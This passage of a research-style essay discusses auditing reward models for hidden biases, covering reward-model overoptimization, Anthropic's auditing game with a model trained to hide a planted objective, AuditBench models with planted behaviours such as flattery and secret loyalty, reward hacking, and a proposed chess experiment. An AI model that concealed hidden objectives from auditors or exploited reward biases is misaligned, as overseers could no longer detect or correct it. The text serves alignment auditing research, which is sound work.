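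The wrong rule often did little harm. In a version of the grid with two blocks, the network gave a reward of about 0 for reaching a block and slightly negative rewards elsewhere. Reaching a block was still the best outcome, so agents trained on this reward did almost as well as agents trained on the true one. But agents trained on the learned reward would fail in a grid with an object that removes all the blocks, because the network would reward them for reaching that object. A correct explanation of a learned reward therefore isn't enough to predict what an agent trained on it will do. The same caution applies to a reward model and the chatbot trained on it.

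### A reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human annotators with a "gold" reward model of six billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Because the gold model can score any answer, they could measure how the gold score changed when a chatbot's answers were selected for high proxy scores.

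For best-of-n sampling, the average gold score, measured from the unselected answers, follows

R = d(α − βd), with d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Here d measures how far the selected answers depart from the chatbot's usual ones, and α and β depend on the proxy. The value of d is about 1.4 for n = 16 and about 2.4 for n = 1,000. The gold score rises until d = α/(2β) and then falls, while the proxy's score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it up to n = 60,000.

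The zero and unit of reward scores are arbitrary, so they also had to set both. They shifted every model so that the original chatbot's answers averaged 0. The answer with the higher gold score always won the comparison, so the labels contained no disagreement from which to set the unit. They therefore rescaled the proxies afterwards using probabilities.

The gold model is a cheap substitute for the annotators, but it is itself a large network that nobody has explained, so an interpreter has no known rule to recover, as Michaud and colleagues did. An interpreter could still use it to find answers that the proxy overrates and look for what they share. Gao and colleagues measured the gap between proxy and gold scores without trying to explain it, and a successor, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), also studies scaling laws.

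### The auditing game

In 2025, Anthropic ran a game in which researchers tried to discover an objective planted in a language model. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), the model learned 52 false claims about what reward models prefer, for example that they favour recipes containing chocolate, and further training taught it to hide what it had learned. *Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that invented biases make the task hard because outside reviewers can't recognise them from the outputs alone.

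The planted answer is in a chatbot, and no reward model needs to have any of the 52 biases. The auditors had to find out what the chatbot was trying to do, which is a different task from explaining a score. They could also question the chatbot, which isn't possible with a reward model that only returns a number.

Anthropic later released a copy of the model built on Llama 3.3 70B. Simple methods that used only its outputs failed to uncover the objective. A sparse feature related to reinforcement learning was active when the model exploited the biases, but Anthropic ran no auditing game with this copy and is unsure whether the feature would have helped a team. *Diff Mining* compares a trained model's scores for the next word with those of the model before training. The words that stood out included "iron" and "Aluminum", which match a planted bias about chemical elements, and "AI", which matches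 the common theme. The equivalent for a reward model with a planted bias would be to compare its scores with those of a copy trained without the bias.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and submitted ten guesses at the planted behaviour. The paper reports success rates, counting a run as successful if any guess was right.

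| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many sampled user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many answers with a prescribed opening | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

A second language model generated the varied prompts for the three most successful tools. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which also work on reward models, gave little benefit on any kind of model. But this result depends on the agent as well as the tools. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent sometimes used a tool too little or failed to turn its evidence into a correct guess. An experienced researcher with the same features might do better.

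### Biases planted in reward models

Several later studies changed the reward itself. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a bonus to an AI judge's reward for one property at a time: particular words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, or the chatbot's praise of its own answer. This lets researchers study how a chatbot learns to exploit a single known bias. But the bonus is added outside the judge's network, so examining the judge's activations cannot reveal it.

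Researchers can plant a known bias in a network through its training labels. Gaebler and colleagues did this with gender stereotypes, and Shi and colleagues did it by reversing the labels of safety pairs, as described earlier. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* includes a reward model with 10% poisoned training examples. In one test with paraphrased answers, a classifier using the model's sparse features scored 92.7%, while one using the raw activations scored 51.4%. The test was about detecting unstable preferences, which is easier than working out what the poisoned examples taught the model.

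*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) comes closer to a blind search. A language model proposes possible biases in words and repeatedly refines them. The paper reports that this method can recover known biases and find new ones. For example, an eight-billion-parameter Skywork model often wrongly favours answers with redundant spacing. No published study seems to have planted biases in a set of reward models, given the models to interpreters who didn't know the biases, and counted both correct answers and false alarms.

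Simulated data provides the most completely specified answer key. In *Selective Tie Learning* (2026), each answer is a list of 20 numbers with a hidden quality q. Ten "core" numbers carry legitimate information about q, while ten "spurious" numbers may only be correlated with it. The labels depend on q and never on the spurious numbers. To stop a reward model from relying on the spurious numbers, the method takes a winning answer, replaces its spurious numbers with those of another answer, and trains the model to treat the original and altered versions as equally good.

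Even here, the rule behind the labels isn't the correct explanation of the network. Take a simplified case with one core number c and one spurious number s, each equal to q plus independent noise. If q and both noises have a variance of 1, the best estimate of q is

(c + s)/3.

The spurious number s deserves as much weight as the core number c, although s had no influence on the labels. An explanation that reports this weight is correct about the network and should not be marked wrong. The answer key must therefore include a direct test of the network, such as changing s while keeping c fixed.

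### Board evaluators trained on comparisons

One can also make a board evaluator more like a reward model. Some early board evaluators already learned from comparisons. In *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training*, Tesauro (1988) argued that experts naturally choose between moves and would find it hard to score every move. He trained backgammon networks on pairs of positions that different moves would produce, using his own choices as the labels.

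Each position passes through its own half of the network, and the two halves share their weights. Each half returns one number V, so with the usual logistic output unit the prediction is

P(a better than b) = σ(V(a) − V(b)).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula used for reward models. It guarantees that swapping the two positions reverses the network's preference and that the network can't prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. On the largest category of test positions, the new network, with about 300 weights, agreed with Tesauro 65% of the time, compared with 58% for an earlier network that had 8,000 weights and was trained on scores.

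Tesauro thought that V could also help a player decide when to offer to double the stakes. But that decision depends on the actual chance of winning, and comparisons don't determine where V is zero, just as they don't for a reward model. In chess, one can set the zero by requiring V to change sign when the two sides swap places.

Shogi programs extended the idea to search. Hoki's program Bonanza used comparison training and won the world computer championship in 2006, and most top shogi programs adopted the method. Hoki and Kaneko (2014), in *Large-Scale Optimization for Evaluation Functions with Minimax Search*, adjusted more than 40 million weights. The main part of their loss adds up

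T(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^(aΔ))

over every legal alternative to an expert's move. Here Δ is the expert move's score after search minus the alternative's, and a is a constant. Each term is close to 1 if the program strongly prefers the alternative and close to 0 if it strongly prefers the expert's move, so the sum roughly counts the moves ranked above the expert's. The table compares T, for a = 1, with the reward-model loss −log σ(Δ). The slopes show how strongly training responds to each comparison.

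| Δ | Shogi loss | Its slope | Reward-model loss | Its slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −1.5 | 0.82 | 0.15 | 1.70 | 0.82 |
| −5 | 0.99 | 0.007 | 5.01 | 0.99 |

The last row shows the main difference. When the program rates the expert's move very low, the shogi loss produces almost no correction, while the reward-model loss produces a large one. A few unusual choices therefore affect a reward model much more than a shogi evaluator. When planting a bias, the same biased labels may have a stronger effect under one loss than under the other.

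A simpler rule worked well in Chinese chess. *Comparison Training for Computer Chinese Chess* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) added the features of the position after the expert's move to the program's weights and subtracted the average features of the positions the program had wrongly scored higher. The trained weights had a win rate of 86.58% against hand-tuned weights for the same features. Each weight belongs to a named feature or combination of features, so an expert's preference for a particular set-up could show up directly in the weights.

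*DeepChess* (David, Netanyahu and Wolf, 2016) used game results to label the comparisons. It paired a random position from a game that White won with one from a game that White lost, and trained a network with cross-entropy loss to pick the position from the game White won. The upper layers process both positions together without scoring either one separately, so the network's preferences could be circular. The two positions also come from different games, which is like comparing answers to different prompts, and a reward model's training data never include such comparisons.

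DeepChess picked the right position in 98.0% of validation pairs, which is surprisingly high for randomly chosen positions, many of them far from the end of a game. David and colleagues set aside individual positions for validation rather than whole games, so positions from the same game could have appeared in both the training and the validation data. They also tested the network on nearly identical pairs that differed in one feature, such as king safety or a passed pawn. They report that it had learned all of these features well, but they had not planted an unusual preference for the test to find.

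### An evaluator that likes early queen moves

No published study appears to have planted a known bias in a chess evaluator through simulated preferences and tested whether explanation methods recover it. In the nearest work, *A Methodology for Learning Players' Styles from Game Records* (2009) tunes the weights of a handwritten evaluation to predict one real player's moves and treats the weights as a description of the player's style. The player's actual preferences are unknown, so the weights cannot be checked against them.

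A simulated judge would provide one. Let a and b be positions reached by two different moves from the same position, as two answers respond to the same prompt. For each position s, let t(s) be the log odds of the expected score for the player who just moved, according to a deep search. Let q(s) be 1 if that player's queen left its starting square within the first eight moves, and 0 otherwise. The judge prefers a to b with probability

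σ(u(a) − u(b)), where u(s) = t(s) + βq(s).

With β = 0.5, the judge chooses the queen move 62% of the time when the two positions are equally strong. The evaluator should start as a network trained to predict human moves, because a reward model also starts from a pretrained model. Researchers would replace its output heads with a single list of weights and train it on the judge's choices with the Bradley–Terry loss. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. Learning a bias that affects only a few comparisons would take many more, but enough data is easy to generate because the engine supplies the labels.

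The bias can hide behind its effect on playing strength. Early queen moves often waste time because the opponent attacks the queen while bringing out other pieces. Suppose they reduce t by 0.5 on average. The judge's liking then exactly cancels the cost, and someone who compares the evaluator's average scores for positions with and without an early queen move will find no difference. Including the search score separates the two effects:

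V(a) − V(b) ≈ λ[t(a) − t(b)] + β̂[q(a) − q(b)].

Ideally, λ is near 1 and β̂ is near 0.5. Without an engine to supply t, we could not distinguish β̂ from a genuine judgement about strength. This is usually the case with reward models.

An evaluator without search may fail to account for coming attacks on the queen, and so overrate early queen moves even if the judge has no bias. The experiment therefore needs a twin evaluator, trained from the same starting weights on the same pairs, with labels from a judge whose β is 0. If β̂ is 0.65 for the biased evaluator and 0.20 for its twin, the planted bias accounts for 0.45 of the 0.65. The table gives the results expected if each method works as described in earlier sections.

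| Method | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Returning the queen to its starting square | After subtracting the change in t, the score falls by about 0.5 more in the biased evaluator |
| Probing for an early queen move | Similar accuracy in both evaluators, so the bias stays hidden |
| Sparse features | A feature for early queen moves raises the score more in the biased evaluator |
| Swapping the colours | No contradiction, because the judge treats both sides alike |
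| Predicting preferences from a description | "Likes early queen moves" helps readers predict the biased evaluator's choices |

The interpreters shouldn't have the twin, which is for marking their results. They should receive a mixed set of evaluators, some with other biases and some with none, and name any biases they find. The number of guesses matters because, if 40 biases are equally plausible, ten different random guesses will include the right one 25% of the time. Marking also requires positions that separate similar descriptions. For example, a position where the queen comes out on move 20 distinguishes a preference for early queen moves from a preference for active queens in general.

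Matches would show how much the bias reduces playing strength, but they should involve several opponents, because ratings from games against a single opponent can rank programs wrongly. *CHSM8* (2026) introduces a chess network that follows instructions about style. One version was rated 1890 from games against Stockfish alone, yet it beat two programs that the same method rated at 2001 and 2021.

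### Are planted biases too easy to find?

A planted bias toward early queen moves is simple, easy to name and comes from one deliberate change. Natural biases may be vaguer and more tangled with legitimate judgements, so a method might pass the chess test and still fail on a real reward model.

*AuditBench* offers the best evidence for this objection. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in some models by training them on documents describing it, and in others by training them on conversations demonstrating it. The models trained on documents were easier to audit. On the document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, tools that use the network's internals raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained on demonstrations, the rate stayed at about 34% with or without these tools. How a behaviour is planted can therefore affect how easy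 it is to find. A reward model learns from examples of choices, which resemble demonstrations more than descriptions, so the judge's bias should enter through the comparisons rather than through a written statement or an added bonus.

Natural biases also vary in difficulty. Fein and colleagues could largely remove the penalty for hedging with a single direction, but not the tendency to agree with a mistaken user. A Skywork model's bias toward redundant spacing is easy to describe once someone has found it. The biases that Christian and colleagues traced to pretraining were present before any preference data was used. A chess version could reproduce this by first training the network on games by players who bring the queen out early, and then using an unbiased judge to provide the preference data.

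A test with a planted answer can still be hard. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) generated data from 20 known features and found that sparse autoencoders generally failed to recover them all unless the features were extremely sparse. A failure under such clean conditions is stronger evidence against a method than a success is in its favour. The models in *AuditBench* are an exception, because they were trained to avoid revealing their behaviour. Ordinary reward models have not been trained to hide their biases, so a method that fails on *AuditBench* might still find those biases.

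The chess experiment can address the objection by making the bias gradually harder to find. Researchers could lower β from 1 to 0.1, or have the judge favour early queen moves only when the player is already losing. Suppose interpreters find the plain bias in 90% of evaluators and the conditional one in 30%. The 30% figure would be the better guide to how often they would find biases such as siding with a mistaken user, which also appear only in certain situations.
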